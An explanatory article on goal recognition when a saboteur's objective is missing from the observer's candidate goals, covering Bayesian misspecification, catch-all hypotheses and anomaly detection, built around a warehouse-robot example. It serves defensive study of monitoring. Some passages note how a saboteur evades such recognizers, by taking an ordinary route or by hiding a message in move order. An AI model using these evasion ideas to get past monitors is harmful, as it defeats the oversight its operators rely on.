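# Goal recognition when an adversary's objective is missing from the list of candidate goals

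## What does a goal recognizer do, and what does it assume about the list of goals?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. A goal recognizer takes a sequence of actions, such as a driver's turns or the commands a computer user types, and returns the goal that best explains them. Proposed uses include crime prevention, elderly care, tutoring software and traffic monitoring. A closely related task, plan recognition, also involves inferring the steps the agent intends to take to reach its goal, and much of the literature uses the two names interchangeably.

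In goal recognition, an observer watches an actor and tries to infer its goal. In nearly all published systems, the observer starts with a list of goals the actor might have, called the candidate set, and chooses its answer from that list. Whoever writes the list has to think of the goals beforehand. This is often easy enough when the actor is a delivery robot or a student doing an exercise. It is much harder when the actor is a saboteur, a team member that secretly pursues a goal harmful to the team, because a saboteur may well want something its teammates have never considered.

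### The standard definition

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines a goal recognition problem by four inputs. The domain model lists the facts that can hold and the actions that can change them, along with each action's preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects. The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start. The candidate set contains the possible goals, each a collection of facts the actor may want to make true. The observations are the actor's actions in the order they occurred, possibly with some missing.

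Their illustration uses lettered blocks that an actor stacks into a word. The candidates are RED, BED and SAD. The observer sees the actor clear the D and put it down, place the E on it, pick up the R and place that on the E. The goal is plainly RED, though it would be less obvious without the last action. In this version of the problem, the recognizer returns a set of goals consistent with the observations, ideally just one. Probabilistic versions rank the candidates by giving each one a number.

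The definition also requires the candidate set 𝒢 to include the actor's real, hidden goal G* (G* ∈ 𝒢). This is the closed-set assumption. Pereira and colleagues also require the answer to be a nonempty subset of 𝒢, so an observer following the definition cannot answer that none of the candidates is right.

The assumption is reasonable because it gives the recognizer a fixed range of answers and lets an experimenter measure how often it picks the true goal. Problems arise when someone moves the recognizer from a benchmark, where the experimenter put the true goal on the list, to a setting where nobody has put it there.

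### Matching actions against a plan library

The older of the two main designs stores known ways of achieving known goals in a plan library and matches observed actions against it. Henry Kautz and James Allen formalized this design in logic in the 1980s, and *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) develops it at length.

One library in that chapter has four top-level activities. Hiking involves going to the woods. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a check involves going to a bank. If the observer sees someone get a gun, they can't conclude anything from the library alone, because it doesn't rule out other reasons for getting a gun. Kautz therefore adds a completeness assumption, that every action that occurs is a step in some activity the library connects it with.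 Now the observer can deduce that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, they could be robbing it, or they could be on a hunting trip and cashing a check on the way. If the observer also assumes that the person is engaged in as few separate activities as possible, they can conclude that it is a robbery.

The deduction is valid only on the assumption that the library is complete. If someone fetches a gun to have it repaired and the library doesn't include that errand, the recognizer classifies them as a hunter or a robber.

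Kautz counted the inability to recognize new plans among his theory's serious limitations, but he kept the completeness assumption because free chaining of actions would generate an infinite number of possible plans. To handle simple mistakes, he suggested a top-level activity called Error, with one variant for each observable action, so that any action is either part of a meaningful plan or an error. This is an early catch-all hypothesis, one that stands for whatever the list leaves out, but it is weak because each Error covers only one action. A run of five strange actions needs five Errors, so under the rule of fewest activities, any single library plan that happens to cover all five is chosen instead.

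Pure logic also cannot express that hunting is more common than bank robbery. *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991) used probabilities to choose among explanations. Its model applies rules to a knowledge base of facts about the world to build a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain statements with numbers for how strongly each one bears on the others. Evaluating the network yields the most probable plans. Using probabilities does not by itself remove the closed-set assumption. Kautz observed that his completeness assumptions correspond to the assumption in Bayesian analysis that the hypotheses exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

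### Recognition by planning

Someone has to supply the plans in a library as well as the goals. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) removed the need for stored plans. Its observer has a domain model and a set of candidate goals, and it calls a planner, a program that computes a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal, whenever it needs a plan. The method keeps a goal if an optimal plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the order they were observed. In the paper's small example, an agent starts in one room and has three possible destinations. After two observed moves, only two destinations still have a shortest route that includes both moves, so the method drops the third.

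This filter is strict. One needless step can eliminate a goal, and an actor that wanders a little can eliminate all of them. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore replaced the filter with probabilities. For each candidate goal G and observed sequence O, the observer calls the planner twice. One call finds the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed actions, at cost c(G, O). The other finds the cheapest plan for G that does not include them, at cost c(G, ¬O). The quantity of interest is the difference:

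Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)

If the difference is negative, the observed actions lie on the cheapest way to G. If it is large and positive, they would be a costly detour for anyone who wanted G. Ramírez and Geffner make the probability of each alternative fall exponentially with its cost and scale the two so that they add up to one. This comes to:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O)))

Here β is the inverse temperature, a number saying how closely the actor's choices follow its supposed goal. As β approaches zero, every goal makes the observations equally probable and the behavior carries no information. With a large β even a small detour counts heavily against a goal. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior probability P(G), the observer's belief in each goal before it has seen anything:

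P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

The factor α scales the results so that the probabilities of the listed goals sum to one. This scaling amounts to assuming that the true goal is on the list, because it divides all of the observer's belief among the candidates. The 2010 definition does not make this assumption explicit.

The paper's example is a walk on an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals, where a straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move √2. After the sixth time step, the lowest-cost route to one of the goals that includes the walk so far costs 7 + 3√2, about 11.2, while the lowest-cost route that does not include it costs 1 + 5√2, about 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for this goal and only 0.8 for a second goal. If β is 1, the formula gives the walk a probability of 0.04 under the first goal and 0.30 under the second, so with equal priors the second goal is more than seven times as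 likely.

The walker eventually reaches a goal other than these two, by a path that is not a shortest route to any goal on the list, so the 2009 filter would have rejected all six candidates. Ramírez and Geffner regarded this as a defect, and it is one when the walker is honest but clumsy. But an empty answer was also the only way the filter could indicate that no listed goal fitted, and the probabilistic method cannot return one.

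They tested the method in six domains. In one, the actor is a hacker who may gain access to servers, vandalize them, steal information or combine these attacks, and the candidate set contains 15 goals on average. With an optimal planner, the hacker's true goal was among the top-ranked candidates in every problem, even when the observer saw only a tenth of the actions. With that few actions, an average of 1.8 goals tied as most likely. A perfect score is possible only if the hacker's goal is always on the list, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles a hacker whose goal is missing from it.

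The likelihoods are rough because the method considers only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not, and ignores the rest. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, the method assigns the observations a probability of one half, whereas counting all four plans would give one quarter. Such errors may have little effect on the ranking of goals, but they matter more when an observer uses P(O | G) to measure how well a goal fits in absolute terms.

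Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, extended recognition by planning to continuous spaces and to observations that arrive one at a time. They score a goal by dividing the cost of an ideal plan for it by the combined cost of the actor's path so far and the best continuation to the goal. A score near one means that the actor has wasted little effort if that is its goal. They remark that an actor far from the ideal plan is probably pursuing some other goal. Their algorithm then divides each score by the sum of the scores for the listed goals. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but so do scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, even though every listed goal then fits badly.

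### An example: the warehouse robot

In an invented example, a warehouse robot moves one step at a time, north, east, south or west. The observer's list of candidate goals contains A to the north, B to the east and C to the south. A robot with a listed goal usually moves toward it but sometimes does something else. A saboteur wants D, to the northwest, which is not on the list.

| Goal | North | East | South | West |
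|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (listed) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B (listed) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C (listed) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| D (unlisted) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The probabilities are the same at every step, and given the goal, each move is independent of earlier moves. For the listed goals, these probabilities correspond to a β of about 1.95 if a move toward the goal earns one point and any other move earns none.

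Suppose the observer begins with equal priors of one third. After one move north, A has a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.78, and B and C have about 0.11 each. A move west has a probability of 0.1 under all three goals, so Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged. Because the observer has no row for D, it treats the saboteur's northward moves as evidence for A and learns nothing from the westward moves. The observer can therefore become nearly certain of a wrong goal.

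### Unlisted goals, unknown plans and incomplete models

In the warehouse, the only thing wrong with the observer's knowledge is that its list of goals omits the northwest corner. The corner is on its map, and a planner could compute a route there at once. Recognition by planning allows any set of facts from the domain model to serve as a goal, so an unlisted goal may be one that the observer could express but has not included. Including every possible goal is impractical because there are too many. A model with only twenty facts allows about a million sets of them, and Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method needs two planner calls for each. Pattison and Long (2010), in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition*, noted early on that Ramírez and Geffner rely on a small set of possible goals that someone supplies explicitly.

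An unknown plan for a listed goal is a different problem from an unlisted goal. A robot might head for A through a service corridor that no robot has used before. A plan library without that route tends to fail, as Vered and colleagues point out, even though A is on the list. Recognition by planning handles this case because the planner finds the corridor on the map. This is an advance over plan libraries, but it does not solve the problem of unlisted goals.

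If the corridor is also missing from the map, the domain model is incomplete. The planner then computes the wrong quickest route to A, so a robot taking the actual quickest route appears to be making a detour. Some methods can recognize goals with incomplete models, but correcting the map does not add D to the list of candidate goals.

These cases can look alike to the observer, since in each of them the listed goals may explain the behavior poorly. They can also occur together. For example, a saboteur may intend to jam a conveyor that is missing from the domain model, so the observer cannot even express the goal in the model's terms. The general condition is called misspecification, meaning that none of the observer's hypotheses describes what produces the behavior. A poor fit is therefore evidence of misspecification, but whether it is also evidence of a hidden goal depends on how well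 the observer can rule out the more innocent causes.

### Open-set and open-world recognition

An observer can give up the closed-set assumption partly or entirely. In research on recognizing human actions in video, *SMART-VISION* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes open-set systems, which must detect when an action is novel, from open-world systems, which must also learn to classify it. In the warehouse, an open-set observer could answer "none of A, B or C". An open-world observer would also add the northwest corner to its candidate set, and it could then recognize the next robot that headed there.

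The analogy is limited because a video system labels something visible, such as a jump or a tennis stroke, while a goal has to be inferred from actions that may each look ordinary. Any robot in the warehouse might move north or west, as the saboteur does, and only the proportions of the saboteur's moves are unusual.

### What observers usually assume about the actor

In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered (2021) surveyed the assumptions behind recognition methods that use a domain model, including assumptions about the actor's attitude to being observed. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. In intended recognition, the actor cooperates and tries to make its purpose clear. A deceptive actor obscures its purpose, or suggests one goal while pursuing another. Keyhole recognition is the default. The observer is assumed to be unsuspecting even in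 the work on deceptive planning that they examined, and they knew of no deceptive framework based on goal recognition with a wary observer.

Deception and unlisted goals are separate problems, although a saboteur may combine them. A robot can feint toward A on its way to B, but both goals are on the list, so an observer that knows the trick can allow for it. If the robot is heading for D, which is not on the list, it can mislead the observer just by taking its normal route.

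Masters and Vered identify 20 assumptions. Unless a paper indicates otherwise, the world is discrete, does not change by itself and responds predictably to actions. The observer knows the domain model and shares it with the actor. The actor is alone, has one goal and keeps to it, and prefers low-cost plans but does not always find the lowest-cost one. Some observations may be missing, but the rest are accurate. A saboteur in a team is likely to violate several of these assumptions because it has teammates, may know that it is being observed, and may weigh costs quite differently from the observer. Masters and Vered point out that an actor can be perfectly rational by its own costs and still look irrational by the observer's.

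The closed-set assumption is not among the 20. Masters and Vered's table of published methods has 17 columns for properties that a method can accommodate, including multiple goals and goals that change, but none for goals outside the candidate set. They mention such goals once, near the end, where they suggest that future models might consider "a goal that is not one of a known set". They drew their list of assumptions largely from what regular contributors to the field had mentioned explicitly, and they do not claim that it is complete. Still, the omission suggests that researchers had built the closed-set assumption into their definitions without treating it as open to debate. Masters and Vered also found that later papers are more likely to address a limitation once authors have acknowledged it in print, which may help explain why the closed-set assumption lasted.

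In the 2024 research proposal *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition*, Kaminka argues that recognition by planning removed the need for a plan library but reinforced the assumption that the observer knows the actor's potential goals. Kaminka names two open challenges, which are recognizing combinations of known goals and recognizing novel goals that the actor knows but the observer does not. Applicants for research funding have a reason to call a problem unsolved, but the published definitions support Kaminka on this point.

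## What does the recognizer conclude when the true goal is not on the list?

Suppose the warehouse saboteur has made ten moves, five north and five west, on its way to the unlisted corner D. Each move north multiplies the odds of A against B, and of A against C, by seven, while the moves west don't change them. If the observer began with equal priors, the odds are now 7⁵, or 16,807 to 1, in favor of A over each alternative. The posterior probability of A, which is the observer's belief after seeing the moves, is 16,807 / 16,809, or about 0.9999. The observer is nearly certain of A even though half of the saboteur's moves did not bring it closer to A.

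### The closest listed goal wins

Watching for longer does not correct the mistake. The speed at which evidence builds up against a goal depends on the KL divergence, the average evidence per observation that separates one probability distribution from another. If P is the distribution that produces the moves and Q is the distribution that a candidate goal implies, then

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

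where the sum runs over the possible moves x. For the saboteur heading to D, this gives:

KL(D, A) = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.64

KL(D, B) = KL(D, C) = ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.61

All three listed goals become less likely relative to the true goal, but A does so most slowly. Each move raises the log-odds of A over B by about 0.97, which multiplies the odds by about 2.65, and ten such moves produce the 16,807 above.

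Berk proved the general result in 1966. As *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) restates it, when independent observations keep coming from one distribution, Bayesian belief settles on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. The true hypothesis has zero divergence, so belief settles on it if it is on the list and otherwise on the closest hypotheses that are. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, note that when the prior puts all its weight on a model that excludes the truth, the posterior does so too. The observer in effect gives D a prior probability of zero, so no evidence can make D more probable.

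Closeness in this sense has little to do with distance on the map. Suppose the robot goes west on four of every five moves and north on the fifth. The northward moves still determine which listed goal is favored. After 50 moves, the odds favor A over B by 7¹⁰ to 1, or about 282 million to 1, even though 40 of those moves were west.

Two wrong goals can also be equally close. Suppose a robot heading for an unlisted corner to the northeast moves north or east with equal probability. The odds between A and B are then 7 raised to the difference between the number of north moves and the number of east moves. After 100 moves, the two numbers are equal in only about 8 percent of cases. In the rest, one goal leads by at least 49 to 1, and a difference of ten moves, which is common, gives 282 million to 1. The observer ends up sure of A or sure of B, depending on chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian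 Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect for two equally wrong distributions. It also cites a worse case from Grünwald and Langford, a classification problem with infinitely many hypotheses in which the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad hypotheses forever and only changes which ones. Making the list very long therefore isn't guaranteed to help if the true goal is still missing.

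### Near-certainty and poor fit

The figure of 0.9999 is correct, but only as a comparison of how well A, B and C explain the moves. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, stress that a posterior expresses only how likely the hypotheses are relative to each other. An observer that places nearly all its belief on one hypothesis can therefore conclude that the alternatives did worse, but not that the favorite is true.

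In ten moves, an honest robot heading for A goes north seven times and once in each other direction. The odds of A over B are then 7⁶, or 117,649 to 1, and A's posterior is 0.99998. The saboteur's was 0.9999, so an observer who saw only the posteriors would have no reason to treat the two robots differently.

The probabilities of the moves are further apart. Under A, the honest robot's sequence has a probability of about 8.2 in 100,000, and the saboteur's has a probability of about 1.7 in a million, which is 49 times lower. Scaling the posteriors to sum to one removes this difference, which was the only quantity that could have given a reason to doubt that the saboteur's goal was on the list.

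The unscaled number is hard to interpret on its own, because any particular sequence of ten moves is improbable. Even the likeliest sequence under A, ten moves straight north, has a probability of only 0.028. The observer needs to compare the number with something, such as what A would typically produce (as significance tests do) or what a further hypothesis would predict.

### When beliefs do become correct

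Albrecht and colleagues study an agent that works alongside others whose behavior it does not know. The agent guesses a set of types, each a complete rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far, and updates its belief in each type as it watches the others act. A goal with its row of move probabilities is a simple type.

Their first theorem concerns agents that keep one type throughout. If the true type is in the guessed set and every guess starts with a positive prior, the observer's predictions eventually come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities of future play. The theorem extends a result that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 for repeated games. That result assumes absolute continuity, which means that the observer gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive.

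This condition applies to infinite sequences of moves as well as finite ones. Every finite sequence has a positive probability under A, so nothing the saboteur does in a finite number of moves can rule out the whole list. But over an infinite sequence, the saboteur's share of westward moves will approach one half with certainty, while under A, B or C it approaches one tenth. The observer therefore gives probability zero to something that is bound to happen, which violates the condition. The simplest way to satisfy it is to put the true behavior on the list with a positive prior, which the observer of an unlisted goal has not done.

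If the true type is on the list, the observer is guaranteed to predict well but may still be unable to identify the type. Albrecht and colleagues imagine a player that cooperates until its partner defects and then, with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, never cooperates again. Once the player has stopped cooperating for good, the observer can predict its actions perfectly but cannot learn from them which of the two probabilities the player had.

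The guarantee also fails if the actor changes type. Suppose that at each step it picks at random between a type that always plays action A and a type that always plays action B. Once both actions have occurred, ordinary updating gives each type a probability of zero, and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues fix this by adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule does. Their proof that this "sum posterior" finds the right mixture requires that the types eventually stop choosing the same actions and stop choosing at random, but the warehouse goals meet neither condition.

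The sum posterior is less extreme in the warehouse, but it gives no better warning. It gives A a probability of 0.67 after the saboteur's ten moves, but only 0.62 after ten moves by the honest robot, which was heading for A. The honest robot scores lower because it strayed east and south, which the saboteur never did.

Fast convergence doesn't show that the recognizer has found the true goal either. In experiments by Albrecht and colleagues, an agent played 78 simple two-player games with ten candidate types, always including the opponent's true one. It often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds and usually within 20. But the warehouse observer becomes just as sure of a wrong goal in ten moves.

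### When a wrong list is good enough

A wrong belief does no harm if it leads to the same results as a right one. To make this precise, Albrecht and colleagues compare two versions of a task. In the ideal version, the agent always knows the other agents' true types. In the actual version, it relies on its beliefs over guessed types. The agent is rewarded only for completing the task.

They call a set of guessed types critical if it can trap the agent in an endless loop, where the agent keeps taking actions it believes will complete the task when only different actions would. In their example, the other player alternates left, right, left, right, and the task is to choose the same action as that player. If the agent's only hypothesis is that the player alternates starting with right, the agent always chooses the opposite action and never finishes. With two other hypotheses, each wrong about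 half the time, it finishes almost at once. The number of wrong predictions is therefore a poor measure of how much they hurt the agent's performance.

If the set is not critical, two guarantees hold. If the agent chooses only actions with a real chance of leading to completion, it keeps some chance of completing any task it could complete with full knowledge. If it chooses only actions it might have chosen with full knowledge, and does not care how long the task takes, it completes the task with the same minimum probability.

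The strongest guarantee also covers time. For any deadline, the agent with guessed types is as likely to finish in time as the agent that knows the true types. This holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the ideal and actual versions, which is a way of sorting the task's states into groups. Finished states may share a group only with other finished states. From any two states in the same group, the ideal and actual versions must have equal probabilities of moving into each group. The two agents need not take the same actions as long as these probabilities match.

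Suppose the observer in the warehouse has to open a gate for the robot, and one gate serves both A and D. An observer that wrongly believes the goal is A opens the same gate at the same time as one that knows about D, so the error does no harm. If D has its own gate, the observer may keep opening the wrong one.

Designers can check for a bisimulation with existing software, but the check requires the true types, so they can run it only for saboteurs they have thought of. The criterion also depends only on whether the team completes its task. A saboteur that copied the team's customer records but let it finish would pass, unless the designers had made protecting the records part of the task.

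### Two catch-all hypotheses

To avoid a critical set in practice, Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a model that learns the other agent's behavior from its actions. If the model is guaranteed to learn that behavior, the set will eventually stop being critical. A learning model can also serve as a catch-all hypothesis with its own share of probability. Whether a catch-all works depends heavily on what it predicts.

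If the catch-all predicts all four directions with equal probability, the obvious choice when an unknown goal could lie anywhere, the observer tends to believe less in an unlisted goal the longer it watches the saboteur. Any sequence of ten moves has a probability of 0.25¹⁰ under the catch-all. For the saboteur's ten moves, this is only 0.57 times their probability under A. The ratio shrinks by an average of 5.5 percent with every move, though chance can raise it for a while. A saboteur heading for D makes four or fewer northward moves out of ten in 38 percent of cases, and four moves north and six west would be about four times as probable under the catch-all as under A.

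A better catch-all admits that it does not know the probabilities and learns them. It can start from a uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible set of four move probabilities as equally plausible. Its prediction for the next move then follows a simple rule:

P(next move goes in direction d) = (n_d + 1) / (n + 4)

Here n_d is the number of earlier moves in direction d, and n is the number of all earlier moves. If the saboteur alternates between north and west, the catch-all assigns a probability of 1/4 to the first move, 1/5 to the second and 2/6 to the third, rising to 5/13 by the tenth. The product of all ten probabilities is about 1.39 × 10⁻⁵, which is 8.3 times the probability of these moves under A. The product does not depend on the order of the moves.

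The table shows how both catch-alls perform as the saboteur continues, moving north half the time and west the other half. The posteriors are based on a prior of 0.01 for the learning catch-all and 0.33 for each listed goal.

| Moves | Equal-probability catch-all against A | Learning catch-all against A | Posterior of the learning catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 8.3 | 0.20 |
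| 20 | 0.32 | 1,080 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 249,000 | 0.9999 |

The catch-all with equal probabilities fails because it is another specific hypothesis, that the robot wanders at random. Its KL divergence from the saboteur's behavior is ln 2, or 0.69, while A's is 0.64, so by Berk's result belief settles on A. Random wandering would have a smaller divergence than A only if the saboteur went north in fewer than 47 percent of its moves.

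The learning catch-all contains many distributions, including some very close to the saboteur's, and shifts weight toward them as the moves come in. This flexibility makes its predictions worse at the start, when it still spreads them over directions that the saboteur never takes. An observer that had a row for D from the start would have D ahead of A by 581 to 1 after ten moves, which is 70 times the catch-all's lead over A. After twenty moves, D's lead would be 312 times the catch-all's, but both leads over A grow much faster than the ratio between them.

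An honest robot triggers the learning catch-all less easily. For the robot that goes north seven times and once in each other direction, the moves are 17 times as likely under A as under the catch-all, and the catch-all's posterior drops from 0.01 to about 0.002.

Lowering the prior below 0.01 delays the observer's warning but does not prevent it unless the prior is zero. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the posterior is only 0.25 after twenty moves of sabotage, but it reaches 0.99 after ten more.

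A more serious limitation is that the catch-all learns only how often the robot goes in each direction. If a saboteur went north in seven moves out of ten and in each other direction once, but repeated them in a fixed order that encoded a message, a recognizer with this catch-all would classify it as heading for A. A high posterior for the catch-all also doesn't prove that the robot has a hidden goal, since a robot heading for A with a wheel that pulls to the west could produce the same result.

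### What probability does "something else" give to the evidence?

The Dirichlet prior works because someone chose it. Scientists also compare theories from a list that may not include the true one, so philosophers of science have long asked whether anyone is entitled to such a choice. A hypothesis such as "robots heading for A go north 70 percent of the time" has definite consequences. To derive any from "the robot wants something we have not thought of", someone must first say how probable each unknown goal is and how a robot would pursue it.

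In the warehouse example, the posterior of the catch-all depends heavily on what the catch-all stands for. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.01 and the saboteur has made its ten moves. If the catch-all stands for goals under which a robot would never go west, its likelihood is zero and so is its posterior. If it stands for random wandering, its posterior is 0.017. With the Dirichlet prior, its posterior is 0.20. If it stands for the fixed set of move probabilities that fits best, which happens to be the saboteur's own, its posterior is 0.95.

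Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists should keep a catch-all hypothesis as a sign of open-mindedness, but not give it a numerical prior. In 1992, John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking part of its probability. He objected that this would give later theories smaller and smaller priors, and that it did not adequately describe scientific revolutions, in which the space of possibilities itself changes.

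Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, build on both proposals. In what they call open-minded Bayesianism, the catch-all contains every probability distribution over the possible observations that no explicit hypothesis covers. They leave its numbers blank. Let τ be its prior and x(O) the probability it gives to the observations O. If P(G) is the prior of a listed goal G on the assumption that some listed goal is right, the posterior of G becomes:

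P(G | O) = (1 − τ) P(G) P(O | G) / [(1 − τ) Σ P(G′) P(O | G′) + τ x(O)]

The sum runs over the listed goals G′. The observer can't evaluate the full expression without values for τ and x(O). But both cancel in the ratio between two listed goals, so the observer can still say that A is favored over B by 16,807 to 1.

Wenmackers and Romeijn call this version vocal, because the symbols for the catch-all appear in every formula. In their silent version, the observer leaves the catch-all out and makes every belief conditional on the true hypothesis being listed. They recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal one when a new hypothesis appears. In the silent version, the closed-set recognizer's 0.9999 is correct, because it is the probability that the robot is heading for A if it is heading for A, B or C.

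This answer makes its condition explicit, but it omits the probability that the condition is false, which is what an observer of a possible saboteur most needs. Wenmackers and Romeijn concede that their framework concerns only conditional belief. They suggest that a very low likelihood under every explicit hypothesis may prompt a search for a new one, but their model doesn't include the decision to start searching.

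When there are only four possible moves, a definite catch-all such as the Dirichlet prior seems better than one whose probabilities are left unspecified. The space of possible move frequencies is small, the prior's assumptions can be inspected, and after twenty or thirty moves the conclusion no longer depends much on the prior. The case for leaving the probabilities unspecified is stronger when a saboteur could act in ways the observer's model cannot represent. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their framework does not explicitly cover changes in what can be observed, so Earman's complaint about revolutions still partly applies.

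His complaint about shrinking priors is less troubling in the warehouse. Suppose each newly listed goal takes half of the probability left in a catch-all that began at 0.01. The tenth such goal starts with a prior of about 1 in 100,000, roughly a thousandth of the catch-all's original probability. If that goal is D, and the saboteur keeps moving as before, about eleven extra moves make up for the lower prior.

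### Updating when a new goal joins the list

Once somebody thinks of D, the observer has to fit it into beliefs it formed without D. Bayes' rule does not cover this step, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses the observer already had.

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate their rule with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1 percent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen is careful and 20 percent if it is careless. All five tests come out positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. With equal priors, comparing these two hypotheses makes her almost certain that the kitchen is careless, even though both made the results very unlikely. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would have made five positive results inevitable. She gives this new hypothesis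 the prior it would have had if she had thought of it earlier, and applies the old evidence to it. With equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

The same rule lets the warehouse observer add D after ten moves. With equal priors for all four goals, D's posterior probability is about 0.998, and the odds of A over B are still 16,807 to 1.

Economists studying choice have reached the same principle of keeping old ratios. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a decision maker who discovers possibilities she had never considered. A state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. They assume that the discovery doesn't change her preferences between acts that differ only in the states she already considered possible.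 Given this assumption, the usual axioms of expected utility, and stable attitudes to risk, they prove that she must take probability from the old states in proportion to how likely each was. If one state was twice as likely as another before the discovery, it is still twice as likely afterward.

Their theory does not specify how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where priors come from either. The observer can therefore use reverse Bayesianism to fix the ratio of A's probability to B's after D appears, but not the probability of D. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule supplies that probability, but it requires inventing a prior after D has appeared. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) let the decision maker hold beliefs about how likely she is to discover something unknown, which comes close to assigning the catch-all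 a probability.

Keeping the old ratios is not always sensible. In *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, Schipper (2025) asks why an agent should keep ratios it formed with a defective picture of the world. In his example, an agent is slightly unsure of its prior. Suppose it gives 90 percent of its confidence to one prior and 10 percent to a rival, and always acts on the prior with the most confidence. It then makes a discovery after which the first prior can be extended in ten ways, each with 9 percent, while the rival can be extended in only one way and keeps its 10 percent. The agent switches to the rival and no longer appears to preserve the old ratios. The switch depends on the rule of acting on the single most credible prior, and an agent that averaged over its priors would avoid it.

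The food inspector's case shows a more practical danger. Her first two hypotheses were really "careful kitchen, good strips" and "careless kitchen, good strips", and the ratio between them is still above three million to 1. But if the strips are contaminated, her test results give no information about the kitchen. Assuming contamination is equally likely in either kind of kitchen, the odds that the kitchen is careless then fall back to almost exactly even. Similarly, an observer that discovers that a saboteur may have been imitating a robot bound for A can keep its ratio between an honest A and an honest B, but should stop using that ratio to guess where the saboteur is going.

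A discovery can also rule out something the observer believed possible. For example, the plan of a newly found corridor might show that the way to A has been bricked up. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend reverse Bayesianism to such discoveries.

Applying old evidence to new hypotheses is risky because an observer can tailor the hypothesis to the evidence. "The robot makes exactly these ten moves" gives the saboteur's record a probability of one and beats A by nearly 600,000 to 1, far more than D does. When the eleventh move refutes it, the observer can make up another that fits all eleven. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses the classical guarantee that belief will merge with the true hypothesis, and offers a forward-looking version that keeps a form of that guarantee. A simple precaution in the same spirit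 is to count only the moves made after a goal joins the list. If the saboteur continues as before, D then needs ten more moves to build its lead of 581 to 1 over A, and made-up hypotheses gain nothing from fitting earlier moves.

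## Can a model of normal behavior alone expose a plan nobody has described?

An observer can notice that a robot is behaving unlike any robot bound for A, B or C without having considered the northwest corner as a possible goal. If the observer knows well enough how normal robots behave, it can treat any other behavior as a possible warning, so nobody has to guess beforehand what a saboteur might want.

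Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* distinguishes two ways of detecting threats. In suspicious plan recognition, the observer has a library of threatening plans, such as leaving a suitcase in a crowded area, and raises an alarm when behavior matches one of them. In anomalous plan recognition, the library contains only normal behavior, and the observer raises an alarm when nothing in it matches.

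Which approach is practical depends on what people know about the threat. Fights have familiar signs, such as sudden limb movements and people coming unusually close to each other, so people can compile a library of them. Attacks on airport terminals are so rare that there are few examples to learn from, and nobody can list in advance everything an attacker might do. But examples of ordinary passengers are plentiful, so a model of normal behavior is more practical there.

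An observer with a library of threats must choose among explanations when several fit. The most likely one is usually harmless, so Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka rank explanations by their expected harm to the observer. An observer with a library of normal behavior only needs to check whether any plan in the library can explain what it sees. It doesn't compare A with B and C, so it avoids the scaling that made the warehouse observer 99.99 percent sure of A.

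Some threats consist of normal actions. Passengers put suitcases down all the time, so a library of normal behavior has to include that action. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka therefore combine the two approaches. Their system first reports any behavior that doesn't match the library, then checks the remaining behavior for plans that could be harmful.

### How SBR finds an anomaly

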